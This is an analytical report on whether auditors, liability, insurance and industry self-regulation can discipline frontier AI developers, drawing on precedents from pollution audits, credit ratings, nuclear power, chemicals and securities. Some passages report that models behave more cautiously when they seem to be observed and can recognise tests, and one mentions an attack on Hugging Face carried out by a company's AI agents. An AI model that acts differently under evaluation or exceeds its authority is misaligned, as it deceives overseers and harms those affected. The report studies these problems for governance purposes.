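An auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to keep its client happy. Most don't lie outright, but they can agree to a narrow scope, accept a doubtful explanation, or describe a serious fault in mild language, perhaps without noticing. A developer that expects trouble from one auditor can hire another. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* finds the same conflict in proposals that would let developers choose among government-licensed verifiers.

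Refusing payment, as METR does, removes only part of the problem. An evaluator of closed models still needs the developer's permission to access the next one, and an organisation that exists to study frontier models can do little of its work without that access. METR was able to test models from DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement because those developers publish their weights, but it couldn't have done the same with an unreleased OpenAI model.

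Some of the best evidence on how much it matters who chooses and pays auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. A court-ordered scheme required plants that were likely to pollute to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that changed this arrangement. The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to the new system, while the others carried on as before.

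Under the new system, plants no longer chose their auditors, who were assigned at random. A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee. Other technicians went back and repeated a random sample of the measurements, so auditors knew that someone might catch a false reading. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The old system was largely corrupt. Its auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited then cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest fall that came mostly from the worst polluters. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the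 new one, so the difference can't be due only to the researchers finding more honest people.

The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The auditors also measured pollution, which a technician can measure again the next week, and nobody can yet measure the safety of an AI model so easily. The plants cleaned up because a regulator would read the reports and could punish them. Duflo and colleagues showed how to make private auditors truthful within a system of state enforcement, but they did not show that private auditors can replace it.

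### Credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. R Street cites their success and Leicht cites their failure before the 2008 crash, and both have a point. An assessment can still be useful when the assessor has a conflict of interest. Borrowers have usually paid for their own ratings since the early 1970s, but for decades companies with high ratings have defaulted on their bonds much less often than companies with low ones.

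Rating agencies do seem to be more generous when the companies they rate pay them. Moody's began charging companies that issued bonds a few years before Standard & Poor's did. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average. Once Standard & Poor's charged them too, its ratings rose to about the same level.

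Competition doesn't necessarily help either, although R Street expects it to. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, 2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two established agencies gave higher ratings, and the ratings became worse at predicting default. When the bond seller picks the rating agency, agencies may compete to please the seller.

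Credit ratings failed worst on mortgage securities. America's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's had given its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. These products were new and complicated, with a short track record, and a small number of banks brought the rating agencies a great deal of business. Frontier AI has the same features, so it is more like mortgage securities than ordinary corporate bonds.

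R Street could answer that the state helped cause this failure. Governments had written credit ratings into the rules on what banks and funds could hold, so the agencies had customers whether or not their ratings were good. This is a fair warning against a law that merely requires every developer to obtain a certificate, but it doesn't explain why ratings rose when issuers began to pay.

### Which remedies need a law?

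Supporters of private ordering rely most on reputation, which needs no law. It works if mistakes come to light. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five years. If a bad report makes it 50 percentage points more likely to lose the contract at once, honesty costs it $2.5 million in expected fees. If outsiders have an even chance of discovering a falsely good report, a reputation worth $5 million is enough to keep the auditor honest. If they have a 5% chance, it takes a reputation worth $50 million. The example is invented, but it illustrates why reputation is weakest for rare disasters, which are what people worry about most in AI. Many of today's evaluators are nonprofits whose staff care about safety, which probably restrains them more than any calculation about fees. A larger industry of commercial auditors might not have that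 advantage.

Reputation works better as a check when reports are published, and a contract can provide for publication. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risks of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions apart from the exceptions it notes. A few months later, METR accepted much weaker terms for its review of OpenAI's monitoring. The developer has to agree to the terms each time, so only a law could guarantee readers the same information about every company.

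Developers could also pool fees voluntarily, by paying into a fund run by an industry body that hires the auditors. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that regulators, business customers or insurers could pay. Insurers would have a reason to want accurate audits, since they lose money if they misjudge a risk. The paper doesn't recommend any one model, because there is little evidence on which works. It does say that auditors should avoid depending on a single client. Other professions often limit the share of an auditor's income that can come from one client to 10% or 15%. An auditor with six equally large clients would get nearly 17% from each, so one that worked only for the leading developers could hardly stay within such a limit.

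Random assignment is harder to arrange when participation is voluntary. A body like the planned Standards Authority could assign auditors to its members, but unlike the plants in Gujarat, a member that disliked its auditor could leave, and a company that expected a bad report wouldn't join. Leaving would at least be visible, and customers might ask why. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to complicated securities, so that issuers could no longer choose their own. Congress replaced the plan with a study, and issuers still choose. The leading AI developers could adopt random assignment now, and whether they do would be a good test of whether they really want independent audits.

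None of these remedies makes a developer obey the auditor. A contract could give the auditor a veto over releases, but the developer would give up a decision worth billions of dollars. Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" with standards approved by government and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This body would need a law, and it would discipline auditors rather than developers. They think someone other than the audited company must pay for audits at AAL-3, and that government will probably have to take part at AAL-4.

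### Too few auditors, and tests that models can see through

Even with a perfect system for paying auditors, there would soon be too few of them. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that only a few hundred people worked full time on evaluating frontier AI for specialised nonprofits and government institutes. METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. If Apollo hasn't grown much since, the six people it is sending to OpenAI are about a third of its staff, and a second developer that wanted the same service would have to wait.

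Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. Few organisations outside the developers could supply that. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, who often have the technical skills and could use the income. Hiring the developers' former employees would be quicker, but many hold shares in the company or have friends there. Chiodo expects auditors who work inside a company to go to its Friday drinks and find it harder to criticise people they like. Yet he also thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, and that access may make them less independent.

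Fear of lawsuits could also keep the pool of auditors small. A developer whose share price fell after an unfavorable audit might sue an auditor with far less money. Developers can promise by contract not to retaliate against honest work, but only a law could protect auditors from claims by other people. A carelessly written law could leave nobody liable for the harm.

The methods are also immature. After the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood's three investigators had six days on site, according to Mother Jones, and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They admitted the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' reports were often wrong or overconfident, or left out important details.

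Models may also behave differently when an evaluator seems to be watching. In August, Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who they seemed to be talking to. The differences were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the person seemed to be an AI company's employee. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says newer ones no longer do, and he told Krywko that the field doesn't know how to solve the problem.

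This weakens the case for giving auditors a veto today. An auditor who blocked a release would often have to rely on evidence that a reasonable developer could dispute, and one who approved a release might have been misled by the model's behavior. But a developer that relies on its own tests has the same difficulty and a stronger motive to believe a reassuring result.

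## Can lawsuits and insurance supply the penalties?

METR and Apollo Research can embarrass a developer that ignores them, but unlike a court, they can't make it pay damages. A company that fears a large court judgment usually buys insurance against it, and the insurer has a reason to check how careful the company is because its own money is at stake. Lawsuits and insurance could therefore give private governance the moderate, regular penalties it mostly lacks.

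### From a lawsuit to a safety rule

Suppose a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer. To win, the hospital usually has to prove that the developer took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this carelessness caused the harm. The court then orders the developer to pay damages, and officials can seize its assets if it refuses.

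The developer buys liability insurance, which pays such damages up to an agreed limit. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes how an insurer can influence its client by requiring a safety standard before it sells the policy, charging careful companies less, inspecting or monitoring them, and refusing to pay a claim if the client broke the policy's terms. A developer that skipped a test might pay a higher premium the next year, which is a much milder penalty than losing its cloud provider.

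Leaving out the insurer's costs and profit, a fair premium is about:

p × q × (D or M, whichever is smaller)

The fair premium depends on the chance of an accident, the chance that a court then makes the developer pay, the damage and the policy's limit. Suppose an accident would do $1 billion of damage and has a 1% chance of happening, and a safeguard would halve that chance. If the developer is certain to pay and the policy covers everything, the safeguard lowers the fair premium by $5 million. If victims win only half the time and the policy stops at $50 million, the safeguard lowers the premium by $125,000, though it protects the public just as much. The developer would still fear having to pay the other $950 million itself, but the insurer would have little reason to insist on the safeguard.

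If courts never make anyone pay, q is zero and so is the premium. Insurance therefore passes on the state's coercion and doesn't replace it. For example, after American workers' compensation laws of the 1910s made employers clearly liable for injuries at work, insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories. Trout reports that injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, although better technology accounts for some of the decline.

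Courts can also help enforce private rules. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, which may be stricter than what companies commonly do. A victim could therefore cite a voluntary standard, such as the risk framework from NIST, the government's standards agency, to show that a developer fell short of reasonable care, even if the developer had never agreed to the standard.

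Liability doesn't require officials to know which safeguard is best, which should appeal to supporters of private ordering. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2025) made this point in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*. Expected damages rise automatically with the risk, and the company chooses how to reduce it. LawAI would let developers and their customers divide liability between themselves by contract, but would not let those contracts limit liability to outsiders, who never agreed to them.

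### What insurers learned from hacking

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, doubt that insurers will do this job well for AI. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), they base their doubts on more than twenty years of insurance against hacking. Trout wrote his article partly in reply. LawAI republished both sides without endorsing either. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that would benefit from a large AI insurance market, though he finished his research before joining and the company didn't fund it.

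Insurers normally estimate p from past losses, but they had little data on cyberattacks because most companies that suffered one didn't have to report it, and so didn't. Attackers also changed their methods. A wave of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers so much that they doubled or tripled many clients' premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI risks to be at least as hard to estimate, since a victim may never find out that an attacker used AI.

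Trout replies that every new risk starts without loss data, and that testing a live AI system is far cheaper than testing a nuclear reactor for a meltdown. He is right that missing data doesn't necessarily rule out insurance. But a model may behave differently outside a test, especially since models can sometimes recognise when they are being tested, and testing reveals little about how much a disaster would cost.

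The insurer also has to know how careful each client is. Cyber insurers relied on long questionnaires that missed important technical details, and they often set premiums by a company's revenue or industry instead, so a company that improved its security might not pay any less. An insurer that demanded a proper inspection risked losing the client to a less demanding competitor, as a strict auditor does. Insurers also lacked good evidence about which precautions worked.

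According to Trout, cyber insurers have recently got better at this by scanning clients' systems continuously and agreeing on certain protections to require, such as a second proof of identity at login. He adds that even a crude premium based on a company's size makes growth more expensive and so slows a reckless race. That would help somewhat, but because such a premium ignores precautions, a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one of the same size. The premium would work like a tax on AI and give no company a reason to become safer than its rivals.

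An insurer can sometimes save more by hiring lawyers than by preventing accidents. After some cyberattacks, lawyers supplied by the insurer kept investigators' findings out of written records so that victims couldn't use them in court. In the formula, this lowers q without lowering p, and it may even raise p, since the company learns less from the attack. Trout accepts that this happens and sees no remedy except government action.

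One proposal would require companies to disclose their safeguards and make them liable for certain catastrophes without proof of fault, so that they gain less by hiding evidence. Geistfeld warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that broad liability without fault could raise insurance costs by more than the added safety is worth, partly because people would pay again for cover they already have through health insurance. This objection seems stronger for ordinary injuries than for a catastrophe that would overwhelm health insurers too.

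Schwarcz and Wolff also favour compulsory reporting, which they think could have improved cyber insurance if it had started twenty years earlier. They are more convincing about what insurers will do if left alone, while Trout is more convincing about what insurers could do under better laws. Neither side offers much support for the view that insurance can work without government involvement.

### What insurers were selling in 2026

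Most business insurance policies predate generative AI and don't mention it, so they may cover AI losses that insurers didn't factor into premiums. Insurers have begun to exclude these losses. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced an optional exclusion for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Hunton's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review of state filings that found 2,369 such exclusions in 49 states by the middle of that year, all for general liability policies.

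CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from coverage. One filing, from the insurer W. R. Berkley, would exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A company being sued would lose its cover for a claim even if the plaintiff only alleged that AI was used.

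An insurer that files an AI exclusion may not use it. AIG told regulators that it expected more AI claims but had no plans to apply its exclusion. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, warned insurers in October that it would advise clients to avoid those that excluded AI, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. CSIS describes the industry as regulating by withdrawal. An insurer that refuses all AI risks may discourage businesses from using AI, but it doesn't tell developers which precautions to take.

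Specialist AI insurance comes closer to the governance Trout hopes for. Beazley asks clients structured questions about how they manage AI, and Munich Re tested an AI mortgage-screening tool before insuring its performance. But some policies cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude systems that the client can't explain, which could rule out most frontier models. Cowbell's policy for AI agents that exceed their authority, due in January 2027, is for small and medium-sized businesses (National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*).

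These specialist policies typically pay no more than $25 million to $50 million per client. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks in 2025, though Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) notes that sources disputed the figure. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case. The head of one AI insurer told the Wall Street Journal that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it.

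A company with Anthropic's cash reserves doesn't much need a $50 million policy, so threatening to cancel one would give an insurer little influence over the company. The policy may still be useful for showing investors and regulators that an outsider has examined the company. Small firms need insurance more, and insurers can probably change their behaviour more easily, but these firms don't train the most dangerous models.

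The attack on Hugging Face shows how uncertain insurance cover can be even for an ordinary loss. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by a British law firm, suggests that a typical cyber policy would cover the victim of such an attack. The company whose agents carried it out is in a weaker position, because its policies may require a human mistake or a "system failure" that meets a precise definition. If the victim's insurer paid and tried to recover the money from the developer, the dispute could still end up in court.

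David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, suggested another use for insurance. Under the White House Accord, a company's staff would report safety problems internally. If managers ignored a report, an insurer might refuse to cover their personal liability. That is a serious threat to executives, but it also gives them a reason to discourage staff from reporting problems.

### When every client has the same accident

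Insurance is cheap when accidents are independent. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of losing $10 million in a year. Their insurer expects about ten claims, or $100 million, and will very rarely have to pay twice that. Now suppose all 1,000 use the same AI model and only a fault in that model can cause the loss. The average loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the remaining year. It has to hold far more capital or refuse to insure the companies.

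Insurers have refused to cover major risks before. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost them $32.5 billion, they restricted or abandoned terrorism cover, and building projects stalled because banks wouldn't lend without it. The government then had to support the market. Anthropic has warned of AI damages that would be uninsurable, whether by one insurer or by all of them together, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

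Trout nevertheless thinks insurers could be most useful here, because an insurer that can't spread a risk has to reduce it. In the 1970s, American nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident every 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report estimated one every 20,000. The insurers' estimate was much closer to the true rate. This is good evidence that experts with money at stake can judge a rare danger, but it may not apply as well to AI, because reactors change slowly and an AI developer may replace its best model several times a year.

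He proposes a mutual, a nonprofit insurer that the developers would own together. It could inspect its members and pay for safety research that helps all of them. A supporter of liability, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, concedes that lawsuits don't give companies enough reason to fund such research, since a company gains little from work its rivals can use for free. A mutual would fill that gap. But half a dozen members can't spread the losses from a catastrophe very widely. They might also prefer a lenient inspector, and a careless developer could refuse to join.

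A post on the University of Oxford's law blogs (2025) suggests making AI developers liable for each other's catastrophes, which would give each a financial reason to watch its rivals. They might then form a mutual insurer on their own, as many large American law firms have done. Developers share an interest in avoiding disasters, and this liability would let courts enforce it by making each company pay for a catastrophe, whether or not it had joined any group.

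### Compulsory cover, and a harm nobody survives

LawAI published a proposal to require frontier developers to carry liability insurance, as an alternative to letting them hire licensed safety verifiers. A verifier that wrongly approves a model may lose some reputation, but an insurer that misjudges it has to pay claims. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has also called for compulsory insurance. A mandate would stop developers from going uninsured, though they could still look for the least demanding insurer unless the law set minimum standards. The mandate would also have to specify an amount of coverage, and it would work as a ban if no insurer would sell that much.

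Compulsory liability insurance cannot penalize companies for risking human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue and no insurer would be left to pay. Insurers would therefore add nothing to the premium for that risk, however large it was. Requiring insurance might still reduce the risk indirectly, since some precautions against smaller accidents also make extinction less likely.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, which regulators could require. Investors put up money in advance and lose it if a defined disaster happens, and the developer pays them for taking the risk. The money is available even if the developer goes bankrupt. But investors wouldn't charge extra for the risk of extinction, since they would die whether or not they had bought the bond.

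Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* recommends punitive damages, which exceed the harm actually done. After a small accident, a court could use them to make the developer pay for the disaster it had risked. If a certain kind of accident happens 100 times for every $5 trillion catastrophe, an extra $50 billion in damages per accident would cover the catastrophe's expected cost. The developer would pay while lawsuits are still possible, but judges would have to guess the ratio of accidents to catastrophes, and American constitutional law generally limits punitive damages to a small multiple of the actual harm.

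A fee collected in advance doesn't depend on anyone surviving a disaster to sue. Trout (2024) proposed a compulsory government programme in which a developer pays a risk-based fee for each large training run, and the fees help fund safety research. The fee would depend mainly on how much computing the run used, which is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of how careful the developer was.

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, reaches a more radical version from libertarian premises. Libertarians think people may do as they like with their own property, but that a factory owner may not poison the neighbours' air with lead dust for free. Someone who risks doing more damage than they can pay for keeps the profits and leaves the losses to others, which Soares regards as a form of theft. A free society may therefore demand that such people have enough money or insurance beforehand. But an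 ordinary insurer would sell cover against the end of the world cheaply, because it would never have to pay out. Soares concludes that developers should pay everyone now for the risk they impose, and pay more if they are reckless. He calls this "apocalypse insurance", though it is closer to buying permission to impose the risk.

Compensating people for the risk they bear could be enormously expensive. Suppose a training run has a one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone, and each of 8 billion people would accept $100 to bear that risk. The developer would owe $800 billion. If the chance were one in a million and people asked for proportionately less, it would owe $8 billion. Nobody knows which estimate is closer, so whoever chose the estimate would in effect decide whether the company could operate. Some people might also refuse to accept the risk for any sum.

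Many libertarians would reject the argument at an earlier step. Murray Rothbard, one of their leading theorists, thought force was justified only against an immediate and direct threat, because governments could use vague future dangers to excuse almost anything. But a rule that lets people object only once the harm is under way gives them no protection against a risk of extinction.

Soares says his scheme needs no state in theory, since people could refuse to trade with a developer that didn't pay. He doubts the world could organise this, and he supports a global halt to AI development, enforced by governments. His argument shows that someone can distrust government and still think developers owe the public something before any accident happens. Collecting payment from companies that refuse would take more coercion than a disclosure law does.

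### The nuclear bargain

The closest precedent for insuring a possible catastrophe is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress passed because private insurers wouldn't fully cover nuclear power stations. Congress has since extended it to 2065. Each operator must buy private insurance. If an accident costs more than this insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute too, up to a fixed amount per reactor. The two layers total about $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to compensate the remaining victims.

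Victims can count on a large sum without depending on one operator's finances, and every owner has a stake in how safely the others operate. In return, the industry escapes liability for the worst accidents. The law doesn't address a harm that leaves no survivors, because it also pays only after an accident.

A similar cap could make a rich AI developer less careful. In the illustrative spending model used earlier, a company that could lose $1.3 trillion accepted a 0.004% risk of disaster. If a cap limited its loss to $16 billion, it would accept a risk of about 0.3%, roughly 80 times as high. A real company would also lose customers after a disaster, so the difference would be smaller. For a small developer that could never pay $16 billion, compulsory insurance up to that amount could give it more reason to be careful.

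Congress could limit the nuclear industry's liability partly because it didn't rely on liability alone to keep reactors safe. A federal agency licenses every reactor, inspects it and can order it to shut down.

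## When have other industries policed themselves successfully?

The American nuclear industry has probably the most admired example of an industry policing itself, a private inspector that works alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency that licenses reactors. Similar efforts in other industries have had very different results.

### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident wanted strict government standards, but it also told the industry to set and police its own standards. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit whose board consists mainly of their chief executives.

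*Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter in the report of the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes how the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects plants. Every two years, a team of about 20 people spends two weeks studying each plant's data and another two on site. A third of the team are permanent inspectors, and the rest are on loan from the industry. INPO matches industry salaries, so its inspectors know as much as the people they inspect.

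INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and tells them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain why at the meeting. A 5 triggers a shutdown, though as of 2011 INPO hadn't given a 5 since the late 1980s. The public never sees the grades. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists confidentiality among the things that make the system work, along with tough language and insurance rates.

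The utilities jointly own an insurer that covers damage to their plants. The insurer can look at INPO's grades and charges less for plants with good ones. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and would probably lose its cover. By 2011 none had tried. AI insurers have no comparable grades to use.

Devanney, a blogger who admires the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), stresses that no law or executive order created it. He thinks the utilities founded it because the Price-Anderson Act had made them share the cost of each other's accidents. INPO's origin is a good argument for letting an industry design its own inspections, but Congress imposed that shared liability.

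INPO's best-known success also involved the government, though INPO supplied much of the knowledge and pressure. From December 1984, its inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees slept on the job. INPO inspected again, held meetings and sent letters, but the company's response didn't satisfy it. The plant kept running until the NRC ordered it to shut down. When the company proposed a plan for reopening, a panel convened by INPO condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

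American reactors have had far fewer emergency shutdowns since the 1980s. It is hard to say how much INPO contributed, because the NRC also became stricter after Three Mile Island and every utility joined INPO. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that when almost a whole industry joins a programme at once, researchers have no non-members to compare with members. Much of the safety work also paid for itself. Recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, an INPO executive told Camacho (*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, 2026).

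Camacho reports that INPO is now struggling to recruit newcomers. Of nine companies in a government programme for new kinds of reactor, only one had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Another, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework without knowing how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. Many of the new companies have never built a reactor, and some come from Silicon Valley and have a different safety culture from the utilities.

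The NRC plans to inspect plants less often, and its chair has justified this by citing the industry's strong safety culture. In the early 1990s the GAO, which audits government programmes for Congress, found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. If the NRC starts to do so, INPO will have less of the support that helped it at Peach Bottom.

### Chemicals

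In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The disaster damaged the whole industry's reputation, and by 1990 only 14% of Americans viewed chemical companies favourably, down from 30% ten years earlier. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that all its members had to adopt.

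The codes listed more than 100 management practices but didn't say how much a company had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste without giving an amount, so a company could arguably comply by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress, and their chief executives signed the results. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently broke the rules, but it never did so in the programme's first decade.

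King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, improved faster than other chemical companies. They used the toxic release reports that American law requires plants to file, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. In 1990, 130 of the companies were members.

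Members of Responsible Care were dirtier than comparable companies to begin with and improved more slowly. When King and Lenox looked only at changes within each company, the difference was no longer statistically significant, so they were cautious about saying the programme did harm. But they found no sign that it made members improve faster. The industry as a whole cut toxic emissions by nearly half over the period and improved faster after 1990, mostly because of companies outside the programme. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn public attention to the companies that hadn't joined.

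Dirty companies may have joined Responsible Care because they needed help, in which case their slow progress is weak evidence about the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used differences in local pressure between a company's plants to try to separate the effect of membership from the effect of being the sort of company that joins. A company joins as a whole, so pressure on its plant in New Jersey may persuade it to join without giving its plant in Louisiana any direct reason to pollute less. In data on 1,523 companies from 1988 to 2001, they found that membership didn't reduce pollution on average. By some of their estimates, it raised toxic air pollution per employee by 7% to 9%, which would cancel about a year of the industry's normal progress.

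Responsible Care may have done better at preventing accidents. Estimates for the same years suggest that it prevented between 0.7 and 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, depending heavily on the statistical method. If the effect is real, a likely reason is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own staff, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours.

The association reformed the programme in 2002 and made outside certification compulsory from 2005. Some members had resisted, and according to Quality Digest, no company wanted another audit. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared 821 plants before and after the change and found that certification had no clear average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no clear effect on accidents either, though neither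 result rules out a small benefit.

Certification may have achieved so little because certifiers checked whether a company had the right management system, not whether it polluted less. An auditor who confirms that an AI developer followed its own safety framework could have the same limitation if the framework's requirements are weak.

### Securities

American stockbrokers have policed themselves under government supervision since the 1930s. In 1938 Congress allowed brokers to form associations that write rules for their members and punish those who break them. The National Association of Securities Dealers registered as one the next year. In 2007 it merged with the enforcement arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

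The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) examines its more than 3,000 member firms and pays for this largely with their fees. It can fine, suspend or expel a firm. Almost any firm that trades securities with the public has to belong, so expulsion usually puts a firm out of business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves most of FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its penalties and can punish FINRA itself.

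FINRA uses these powers regularly. In 2016 it brought more than 1,400 disciplinary cases, imposed fines of about $174 million, expelled 24 firms and barred 517 people from the industry. No private body in AI has done anything comparable. FINRA's figures measure its activity, not how much misconduct it prevents. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used FINRA's public records and found that about 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct. About half of those caught lost their jobs, and 44% of those who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year.

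The worst failure of FINRA's predecessor involved its most powerful members. In the early 1990s, Nasdaq dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. The economists William Christie and Paul Schultz showed in 1994 that for 70 of 100 large stocks, the dealers almost never used odd eighths. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at their customers' expense. In 1996 the SEC concluded that FINRA's predecessor had known of such problems and failed to act, and made it spend $100 million on better enforcement. Outsiders could discover the pattern because the prices were public, and a government agency could then punish the private enforcer.

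Government supervision didn't prevent every failure. Bernard Madoff ran an enormous fraud at a firm that belonged to FINRA. The SEC missed it too, despite repeated warnings, so defenders of private governance can fairly point out that the public regulator did no better. A review that FINRA commissioned in 2009 found that FINRA had mishandled warnings about another large fraud, run by Allen Stanford.

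The SEC has also tried voluntary supervision. In 2004 it started a programme that let the largest investment banks assess their own risks. The banks badly underestimated what a fall in house prices would do to them. In 2008, after Bear Stearns collapsed, the SEC's chairman ended the programme and called it "fundamentally flawed".

### Californian groundwater

Pasadena could do little about its smog but had more success with its groundwater. The city shared an underground reservoir, the Raymond Basin, with about 30 other users, and together they pumped out over a third more water each year than it could safely supply. California law encouraged this because years of pumping could strengthen a user's legal claim to the water.

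Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes how Pasadena and the other users of a groundwater basin came to limit their pumping. Pasadena first tried to negotiate, then sued the other users in 1937. The court asked a state agency to find out how much water the basin held and who was taking it. Once the users had the same figures, they could see that a trial would be expensive and that any of them might lose badly. All but one agreed to cut their pumping in the same proportion. In 1944 the judge made the agreement binding on all of them, including the company that had refused.

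The users wrote the rule themselves, but the state agency monitored compliance as "watermaster" and the court could punish anyone who broke it. The watermaster published how much each user pumped, so users could check on their neighbours. Violations were rare, and the basin recovered.

The nearby West Basin had hundreds of water users and a more urgent problem, because seawater was seeping into the wells near the coast. Its users signed an interim agreement that took effect only once those with about 80% of the water rights had joined, so nobody had to cut back alone. The city of Hawthorne refused to join, but a court judgment bound it in 1961. Similar efforts in the following years failed in San Bernardino County, where the area was far larger and the users had less in common.

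These cases are fairly good evidence for self-government. Users found a solution that suited each basin, and no official in Sacramento designed the agreements. But the users negotiated during a lawsuit, with facts from a public agency, and a court made the last holdouts comply.

King and Lenox explain that chemical companies lacked the same motive because pollution hurts them mainly when it damages the industry's reputation, whereas a pumper who ruins the basin loses his own water. An association can protect its industry's reputation by improving its members' conduct, but also by changing what people think of them, and AI companies have both options too.

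### Diamond traders and the people they never met

New York's diamond district is the best counterexample. *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992), by the legal scholar Lisa Bernstein, describes how dealers traded valuable stones on credit with little more than a handshake. Courts were of limited use because lawsuits are slow and a dishonest dealer can leave the country with the stones in his pocket.

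The Diamond Dealers Club had about 2,000 members, who agreed to take their disputes to the club's own arbitrators. Anyone who went to court instead risked a fine or expulsion. If a dealer didn't pay what the arbitrators awarded, the club posted his name and told diamond exchanges around the world, after which he could hardly trade anywhere. Many dealers also belonged to the same Orthodox Jewish communities, so a dishonest dealer could lose his standing among family and friends.

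A New York court could enforce the arbitrators' decisions, but the dealers seldom needed it to. Their experience shows that order doesn't always depend on officials who are ready to step in, and that a private system can work with many members if exclusion is a serious enough penalty.

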